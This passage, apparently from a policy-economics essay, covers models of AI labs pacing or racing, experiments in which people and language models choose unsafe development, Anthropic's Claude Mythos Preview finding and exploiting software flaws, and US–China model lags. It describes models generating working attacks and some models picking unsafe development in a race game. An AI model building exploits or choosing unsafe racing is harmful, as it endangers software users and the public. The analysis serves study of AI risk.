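Racing from the start against a rival that paces until it notices is worth

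B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − a + bg + λ)s) ds + e^(b(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − a + b + λ)s) ds.

The first integral covers the time before the rival notices, and the second covers the time after. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)). In the middle range of hazards, pacing is an equilibrium only if B(L) is no larger than this value, which sets a maximum lag.

To illustrate how long that might be, we measure time in years and use the invented values a = 0.5, b = 0.45, r = 0.1 and g = 0.5. The table gives payoffs in years of current profit.

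| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Both race | Both pace | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 months |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16 months |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 3.8 years |

With a hazard of 0.03 and a lag of one year, a firm that secretly raced would get 15.5 instead of 13.3, so the agreement would fail even though both firms prefer pacing to an open race. With a hazard of 0.10, the agreement would hold despite the same lag. Companies disagree a good deal about how dangerous their technology is, and the agreement needs enough openness to deter the one that worries least. A six-month gap between internal and public models would be too long for a firm that believed the hazard in the first row, but harmless for one that believed the hazard in either of the other rows.

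The paper suggests that companies could shorten the lag by committing to show their internal progress to an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A shorter lag would make pacing possible in more cases, but each company would still have to expect the other to pace, because it is an equilibrium for both to race at every lag.

In the middle range of hazards, the agreement holds because each firm threatens to race forever after any sign that its rival has sped up. In the model, such signs are never wrong. If observers could make mistakes, a single false alarm would end the agreement for good. With a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of an accidental race within ten years. Real firms would probably want a milder response, such as a temporary speed-up, but that would discourage cheating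 less.

### People and language models in the same race

In these models, firms calculate perfectly. An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some idea of how people behave. In it, 338 people chose between safe and unsafe development in a repeated race. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. A caption in the paper reverses this pattern, but the tables are clear.

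The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the others had played. About 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but this was one of the paper's weaker results. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). When the player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, the estimated effect was the opposite, with players who were further ahead more likely to take risks.

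The scoring may explain why players responded more to their opponent's last move than to their own position. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, while players could earn at most 2.4 units in any round. One unsafe choice produced a half-step lead, which was enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who made none would earn about 103 units on average, while two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 each. Copying an opponent's unsafe move was a sensible way to avoid losing by half a step, so players needn't have done it out of fear or spite.

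The experiment has further limits as evidence about AI companies. Both players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so it provides no evidence about hidden capabilities or slow detection. The players were strangers competing online for a few pounds, whereas a company's decision involves many people, some of whom may have the job of raising objections.

Companies may also leave some of these decisions to AI agents. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models varied far more than the averages for people in different risk groups did.

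| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of these patterns, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of them.

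A short instruction describing the company's executive as a risk-taker, instead of as very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. By contrast, people's own attitude to risk had hardly mattered. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of what it would do under a different company's instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. Larger models may well do better, but the study doesn't show this. The researchers also ran races with three to five players and found no consistent effect of adding competitors, but the payoffs changed with the number of players,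 so the test didn't isolate that effect.

### Restarting, and more than two firms

The models disagree about whether openness helps partly because they give firms different choices.

| Model | What firms learn late or not at all | Can a firm change its mind? | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | The rival's progress | No, release ends the race | None |
| *Racing to Ruin* | That the rival has stopped | No, stopping is final | Development |
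| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The rival's internal capability | Yes, at any time | Deployed systems |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether the technology is safe | Yes, a firm can withdraw a release | Deployment |

The assumption that a stop is final matters most in *Racing to Ruin*. It makes stopping first very risky, since the firm can't restart even if its rival never stops. A laboratory that could restart would risk only the ground it lost during a trial pause, so it might be readier to go first. But its rival would also learn less from seeing the pause, because the laboratory could resume the next day, and somebody would have to keep checking. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption by arguing that rebuilding teams and equipment could be too expensive. That is reasonable for a company that has dismissed its researchers and sold its chips, but much less so for one that has agreed to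 a six-month pause. They leave restarting to future work. Their later paper allows it but doesn't include firms that would never stop, so neither paper covers a possibly untrustworthy rival that pauses and could secretly restart.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a hidden system harms nobody until its owner deploys it. If an AI system could cause a disaster while still in the laboratory, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger immediately. That would make cheating less attractive, but any secret racing would expose everyone else to a risk they could not see.

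In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, and it can learn from a rival's release without releasing its own system. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early, to waiting too long for each other's results, to rightly holding back. In some cases both release early only because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. Such a race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because a safe result for one then makes a safe result for the other more likely, and being first is worth more when both products can stay on the market. The conclusion depends on being able to undo a release, which is possible for a model that runs on the company's own computers but not for one whose files anyone can download.

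All four models have only two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling holds for any number of firms when stops are visible immediately, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same decision. Their results on trust cover only two firms, and more competitors would make the problem harder. If each of five firms is 90 per cent likely to stop when the others do, the chance that all five stop is only 59 per cent, and in the model the danger remains if even one firm carries on.

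## Claude Mythos Preview and what a safety warning tells competitors

A laboratory can also choose what to tell its competitors, and it has a good reason to disclose a danger that other people could reduce. Anthropic faced this choice in the spring of 2026, when one of its unreleased models turned out to be very good at breaking into software.

### The announcement of 7 April 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested the model. Testers gave it a program and a short request to find a security flaw, then left it alone. It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines over the internet. That search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The model was also much better than its predecessor,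 Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into working attacks. Starting from known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if laboratories released them carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic kept the details of the flaws secret because more than 99 per cent of them still had no patch. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so that people could later check that it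 had held them in April.

Anthropic gave up less than it might seem by withholding the model from the public. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

### How soon a rival had a similar model

The plan depended on a head start. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, and Graham told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months. Security executive Alex Stamos, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, thought defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download, became a problem.

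OpenAI took at most 36 days to release a comparable model, so Graham's shortest estimate was at least five times too long. On 13 May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The post also mentioned a smaller, cheaper model that did as well with more guidance from the user.

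There were signs of this at the time. Axios updated its April story to add that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, which it would give only to a small set of companies. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company was finding "similar results to Anthropic". Graham may have known more than he said in public, but anyone who relied on his forecast would not have seen that a rival was weeks away.

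Anthropic's Mythos Preview was probably still a little better than GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares GPT-5.5 with a newer version of Mythos Preview. On a simulated attack against a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, a difference that could easily be luck. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders.

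Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which gathered about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests, calls Mythos Preview a major advance in turning flaws into working attacks. But this advance over earlier models did not give it a long lead over OpenAI. AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the previous trend in the length of tasks models could complete.

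A short lead strengthens the case for giving many defenders access quickly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) objected to limiting such systems to a very small number of approved partners, because "attackers will not wait". Fifty organisations could not repair all the world's software in five weeks. But a larger group is harder to vet, and OpenAI also wanted stricter checks for its more powerful systems. By October Anthropic was also offering its best models to vetted security professionals, in three tiers.

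### Whether the warning sped anyone up

GPT-5.5 appeared soon after Anthropic's warning, but OpenAI must have started developing it earlier. At most, the warning could have changed when OpenAI released it and to whom.

A week after the warning, OpenAI announced wider access to its cybersecurity tools and a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the warning, although its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic and the program had existed since February. Unlike rushing the next model, giving more defenders access does not make a race more dangerous.

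OpenAI's release schedule from before the news would help settle the question, but the company has not published it. Even it might not isolate the effect of the warning. Internal documents describing Mythos as a step change had already leaked in late March, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*. Anthropic also published test scores with its warning, so competitors did not have to infer how good the model was. Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's plans.

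### A rumour about mathematics

A clearer example came in September. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. It had begun training a much stronger internal model a few days earlier, and it now set large groups of AI agents to work on all the problems still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had solved one by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

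The rumour was exaggerated. It apparently came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. They were collaborating privately, outside Anthropic's research. OpenAI learned what they had actually proved only after finishing and checking its own proof.

OpenAI says the rumours helped inspire its effort, which is much better evidence of news speeding up a competitor than anything in the Mythos case. But it also credits the new model's performance, and a company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, so the rumours may have moved the attempt forward by only a few days or weeks. The attempt was also easy to bring forward because a company can reassign computers in hours, while training a new model takes much longer.

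### Why advanced laboratories stay silent

In Ding's model, a laboratory has found solid evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. The laboratory is either advanced or not. Advanced laboratories find dangers more often, so even a warning without technical details suggests that the laboratory is advanced. Defenders respond to a warning by reducing the danger. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up its research.

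The rival gains more from accelerating if the laboratory is advanced, because there is more to catch up on. Suppose accelerating gains it 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise, and loses it 4 in either case, including the added risk of an accident. The rival then accelerates only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 40 per cent likely to be advanced. This threshold is u = 0.4. Suppose also that 60 per cent of laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced (q = 0.6).

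A laboratory gains b from warning and pays a reporting cost, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and C. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and any other laboratory loses the smaller amount K_L. When the rival accelerates after a share x of warnings, the share of advanced laboratories that warn is

(b − K_H x) / C,

and the share of the others is the same with K_L in place of K_H. Advanced laboratories are therefore the more likely to stay silent, because they have a more valuable lead to protect.

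Take K_H = 2, K_L = 1, C = 6 and b = 1.4. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A warning would then be 60 per cent likely to come from an advanced laboratory, and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, no advanced laboratory would warn, and it would have no reason to. In equilibrium it accelerates just often enough to keep its belief at exactly 40 per cent, where it is indifferent. Ding shows that x = b / b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

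b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

Here b† is 2.8, so the rival accelerates after half of warnings.

| Benefit of warning (b) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Rival accelerates after a warning | Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | Accelerations per 100 dangerous findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7% | 15% | 50% | 40% | 5 |
| 2.8 | 13% | 30% | 100% | 40% | 20 |
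| 3.5 | 25% | 42% | 100% | 47% | 32 |

If a government doubles the benefit from 1.4 to 2.8, perhaps by paying for reports, it gets twice as many warnings. The rival also becomes twice as likely to accelerate after each warning, so accelerations quadruple. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 40 per cent, so a regulator who tracked only that share would miss these changes.

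The belief stays exactly constant because there is only one rival, whose threshold is known. Ding finds that if rivals differ in how much acceleration hurts them, their belief rises somewhat with the reward, but less than it would if they did not respond.

When b is no more than K_L, silence can also sustain itself. No laboratory warns, because the rival would assume that any warning came from an advanced laboratory and would accelerate. Ding thinks this outcome is fragile. A laboratory with little progress has the most to gain by warning, so a sensible rival should guess that an unexpected warning came from such a laboratory.

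### When a warning makes an accident less likely

A warning reduces the chance of an accident by prompting repairs, but raises it if the rival rushes. If repairs lower the chance by 3 percentage points and rushing raises it by 4, warnings reduce risk on average as long as the rival rushes after fewer than three quarters of them.

Ding shows that a warning must reduce the overall risk of an accident if the accident would hurt the laboratory too and the lower risk is its only reward for warning. Preparing the report takes resources and may shrink the laboratory's lead, so it would warn only if it expected the accident to become less likely overall. If there is also an outside reward, the laboratory may warn for that reward even when it doesn't expect the risk to fall.

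If the laboratory would lose 25 units in an accident, the repairs alone are worth 0.75 units to it. The rest of b has to come from outside the laboratory.

| Outside reward | Total benefit (b) | Rival accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk per dangerous finding, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 27% | −0.10 |
| 0.30 | 1.05 | 38% | −0.11 |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | 50% | −0.10 |
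| 1.35 | 2.1 | 75% | 0 |
| 2.05 | 2.8 | 100% | +0.20 |

A small reward helps slightly because it brings out warnings that laboratories would otherwise withhold. A large one does more harm than good.

Publicity is also an outside reward. In a podcast on 21 April, Altman called the way Anthropic had presented Mythos "fear-based marketing". If the announcement won Anthropic customers or prestige, the company's willingness to warn is weaker evidence that the warning made people safer. The warning could still have reduced risk, but the evidence for that would have to come from the flaws that defenders repaired. The guarantee also fails if a laboratory mainly protects its own users while the rival's haste endangers everyone else.

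### Reporting in confidence

A laboratory could instead warn defenders confidentially, without telling its rivals. Suppose b is 1.4 for a public warning and 1.2 for a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.2, but avoids a loss of 2 if the rival would have accelerated after a public warning. It is therefore indifferent between the two when the rival accelerates after 10 per cent of public warnings. If the rival accelerated more often, all advanced laboratories would report confidentially. Only other laboratories would still warn in public, and the rival would have no reason to chase them.

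The existence of the confidential channel thus cuts acceleration after a public warning from 50 to 10 per cent. The share of advanced laboratories that report the danger rises from 7 to 20 per cent, and about half of those that report do so in public. Among other laboratories, the share that report rises from 15 to 22 per cent. With the accident figures above, the reduction in risk per dangerous finding grows from 0.10 to 0.51 points, and in Ding's own example it grows more than sixfold. The rival's belief about who sends public warnings again stays the same.

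In this example, with the same outside reward of 0.65, a confidential channel alone would do as well as public warnings even if each report prevented only about a quarter as much harm as a public warning.

These results hold only if the channel does not leak. Project Glasswing gave more than 50 organisations access to the model itself, and one of the main partners, Google, builds competing models. News of Mythos had already leaked from Anthropic. A government office or a small independent body might be more discreet, but it would still have to report the flaws to the people who repair the software, and they might guess where the report came from.

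### When news of progress discourages a rival

Economists who study patent races have found reasons for a firm to tell rivals about its progress. According to Ding, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) show when an announced breakthrough leads a rival to give up. Shao and colleagues (2026) study milestones that reveal both that a goal is feasible, which encourages a rival, and that the firm is further ahead, which discourages it. Firms disclose these milestones when the discouragement is stronger. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, an earlier version of his argument, finds that a firm has reason to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly, since a rival then saves money by giving up.

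The two effects depend on how much extra effort would still achieve. Suppose winning a market is worth 10 to a firm, and accelerating costs a rival 1.

| What the rival learns about the other firm | Chance of winning at the planned pace | Chance if it accelerates | Gain from accelerating, before the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not advanced | 70% | 75% | 0.5 |
| It is ahead but within reach | 30% | 50% | 2 |
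| It is too far ahead | 5% | 7% | 0.2 |

A warning leads the rival to accelerate only if it can still catch up and the danger is not too frightening. Ding's model assumes that an advanced laboratory is still within reach, and he notes that a lead too long to overcome would reverse the result. In the main example, the rival would never accelerate after a warning if confirmation of the danger raised the cost of acceleration from 4 to more than 6.

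In the conditions of 2026, news of a rival's progress was more likely to encourage an AI company than to discourage it. OpenAI was weeks behind Anthropic, and a company that comes second with an AI model can still sell it, whereas the loser of a patent race may get nothing. The mathematics rumour encouraged OpenAI for a different reason, because it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind, and OpenAI had a new model and enough computers to test this within days.

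Secrecy can also slow firms down when they are unsure whether a project is any good. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models two competitors that each receive signals about the same risky project. If the signals are private, a firm about to move first can't tell whether its rival has held back because of bad news, so it waits for more evidence. As a result, firms invest later when signals are more likely to be private. An announcement that the project works would remove that reason to wait.

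### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Ding's model assumes that everyone accepts the evidence of danger, but real competitors may suspect that a laboratory is exaggerating to slow them down or to advertise its product. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, starts from this suspicion. Two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence. Because both fear losing their position, they require too high a level of risk before acting, and they fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling. A laboratory that discloses selectively to make the danger look worse also undermines trust in the evidence it shares.

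It takes little suspicion to make a warning useless. Suppose a danger is present 20 per cent of the time and that a laboratory that finds it always gives warning. If a laboratory that finds nothing never does, a warning proves the danger. But if it gives a false warning one time in four, the probability of danger after a warning is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.

A rival that starts a safety project only when the danger is at least 60 per cent likely would ignore the warning if it thought false warnings came more than one time in six.

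Anthropic's digital fingerprints help with part of this problem because they prevent the company from inventing a flaw later and claiming to have known about it in April, but they do not show how serious the remaining flaws are. AISI's tests were more useful because AISI had no model to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

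The conference paper finds that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. These rivals are also the most likely to think they can catch up, so a warning they believe may make them hurry. A laboratory with a long lead is less likely to prompt rivals to race, but it needs an outside tester such as AISI to persuade them that the danger is real.

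## Estimating how far apart AI developers are

According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced the comparable Claude Mythos Preview. It is harder to judge how soon a Chinese company could release a comparable model, and Americans have been badly wrong about Chinese AI before.

### The DeepSeek surprise

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI and security, estimated that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. The United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and many officials and investors doubted that a Chinese company could build a leading model without them.

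On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier and had said little about how it worked. A week after R1 appeared, the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Donald Trump called R1 a wake-up call.

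Much of the evidence had been public for weeks. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024, and in December it released V3, the model it built R1 from. On a scale in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

The December paper on V3 also contained the figure that later alarmed investors, a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips and priced each hour at $2. Outsiders could check whether that was enough. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that the model uses on each token (a word or part of one). V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

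6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To finish in the reported time, each chip had to average about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or a third of the H800's top speed at ordinary precision. That is a normal rate, so the figure is believable, but it covers one training run and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Investors who compared it with an American company's whole budget were comparing different things. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

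An Epoch AI analysis from that month found that R1 rivalled o1 and cost a thirtieth as much to use, according to *Open-weight models*, the research group's list of its work on the subject.

Schmidt's estimate was too long for reasoning models, but a four-month lag was unusually short. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes R1 to a company that switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies did.

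### Benchmark lag

Most estimates since then compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They usually track open-weight models, because anyone can test them and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's combined index than Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model that Alibaba released the same day.

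Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used that index. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's earlier study of 2023 to 2025. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Their main rule favors open models, because noisy scores make it harder to show that the leading model is better.

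*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It matches each leading open model to the earliest closed model with the same score, and finds lags from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best open model in its data, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked equal to two-month-old American models.

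CAISI's method comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the problem with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a problem about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

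The choice of problems explains most of the difference between the estimates of eight months and two months. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and never published, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which made it harder to favour American companies through the choice of tests. One might suspect such favouritism because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls.

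*How far behind are open models?* also finds a longer lag on private tests. Across its 17 benchmarks, the lag is four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train on problems like those in a public test, or accidentally collect the answers in data from the web. American developers can do this too, so it shortens the measured lag only if the followers do it more than they do.

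GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the estimated gap between developers depends on the test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the model's hacking skills, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers several fields and quotes Z.ai's own claim.

| Test | American model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
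| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

It is even uncertain whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Edwards and Emberson found a slightly longer lag in 2026 than before, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it has shrunk since V3. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months.

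Measuring the gap in months also leaves out price. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at one of UK AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. UK AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did not tune its set-up for them.

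### Hacking ability

For a laboratory deciding whether to release a model like Mythos Preview, rivals' lag in hacking matters more than their average lag across all subjects. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and at first Amodei seemed to have been wrong. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

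In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives separate scores for two cybersecurity skills. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4 per cent on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5. A single "cyber" score would hide this difference, and turning flaws into attacks is closer to what an attacker needs.

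Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and reported in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which is at the short end of Amodei's range. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated that open models lagged by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

A model can trail American models by half a year and still be dangerous. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

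### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. They also note that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of distillation, because ChatGPT's answers are common on the web and V3's training data could have included them.

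Because of distillation, past lags measure how fast a rival catches up when it can use the leader's product, not how long it would take alone. If a laboratory keeps its model private, rivals cannot distill it, and the lead may last longer than past lags suggest. UK AISI warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

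Copying may also produce uneven skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests copying as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results. That is plausible, but a company that put little effort into its model's hacking skills would get the same pattern.

### Counting chips

Analysts can also use a rival's compute to estimate what it can build. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the training run. American analysts similarly used estimates of Soviet uranium supplies to judge Soviet bomb-making, but those estimates were wrong.

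Export records show what sellers shipped legally, but leave out smuggled chips, chips that a company rents abroad, and chips made in China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The export rules also have gaps. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US controls and sold it to Chinese customers until the controls were tightened a year later.

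Even a perfect count would have predicted the lag badly. In Epoch AI's data, the updated R1 of May 2025 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older and had taken about eight times as much compute to train. In December 2025, five months after the release of xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of its score with less than a hundredth of the compute. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in compute between the two models. Followers can use better methods than the leader had, and they may be distilling the leader's models.

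Chips matter more for things that benchmarks don't measure. A company with ten times as many chips can run more experiments at once, serve more customers and put more AI agents to work on research.

### Models that stay inside the company

Every lag above is between models that outsiders could test. Edwards and Emberson point out that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so the true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than the measured one.

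Suppose the leader keeps a model private for h₁ months before release and the follower keeps its own for h₂. If outsiders see a lag of P months between the two releases, the real lag is

P + h₁ − h₂.

According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after that, so it was 14 months behind, minus however long it had kept R1 secret. Schmidt's estimate of a two- or three-year gap was still too long, but by less than it seemed in January 2025.

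OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. In 2025, according to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and planned to hold it back for months. Redwood Research thinks such delays are now unusual, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. This explanation fits ordinary products better than models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its capabilities.

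An American laboratory knows its own h₁ but not h₂. If the public lag is three months and the laboratory's own delay is one month, it would think itself behind only if it believed a Chinese company had been withholding a model for more than four months. Chinese companies have mostly released models quickly to win users. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. If that becomes common, public scores will be a less reliable measure of Chinese capabilities too.

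Governments may not know either delay, and letting outsiders into a company helps less than one might hope. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. Much of the evidence, according to METR, was private, including internal tests and the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

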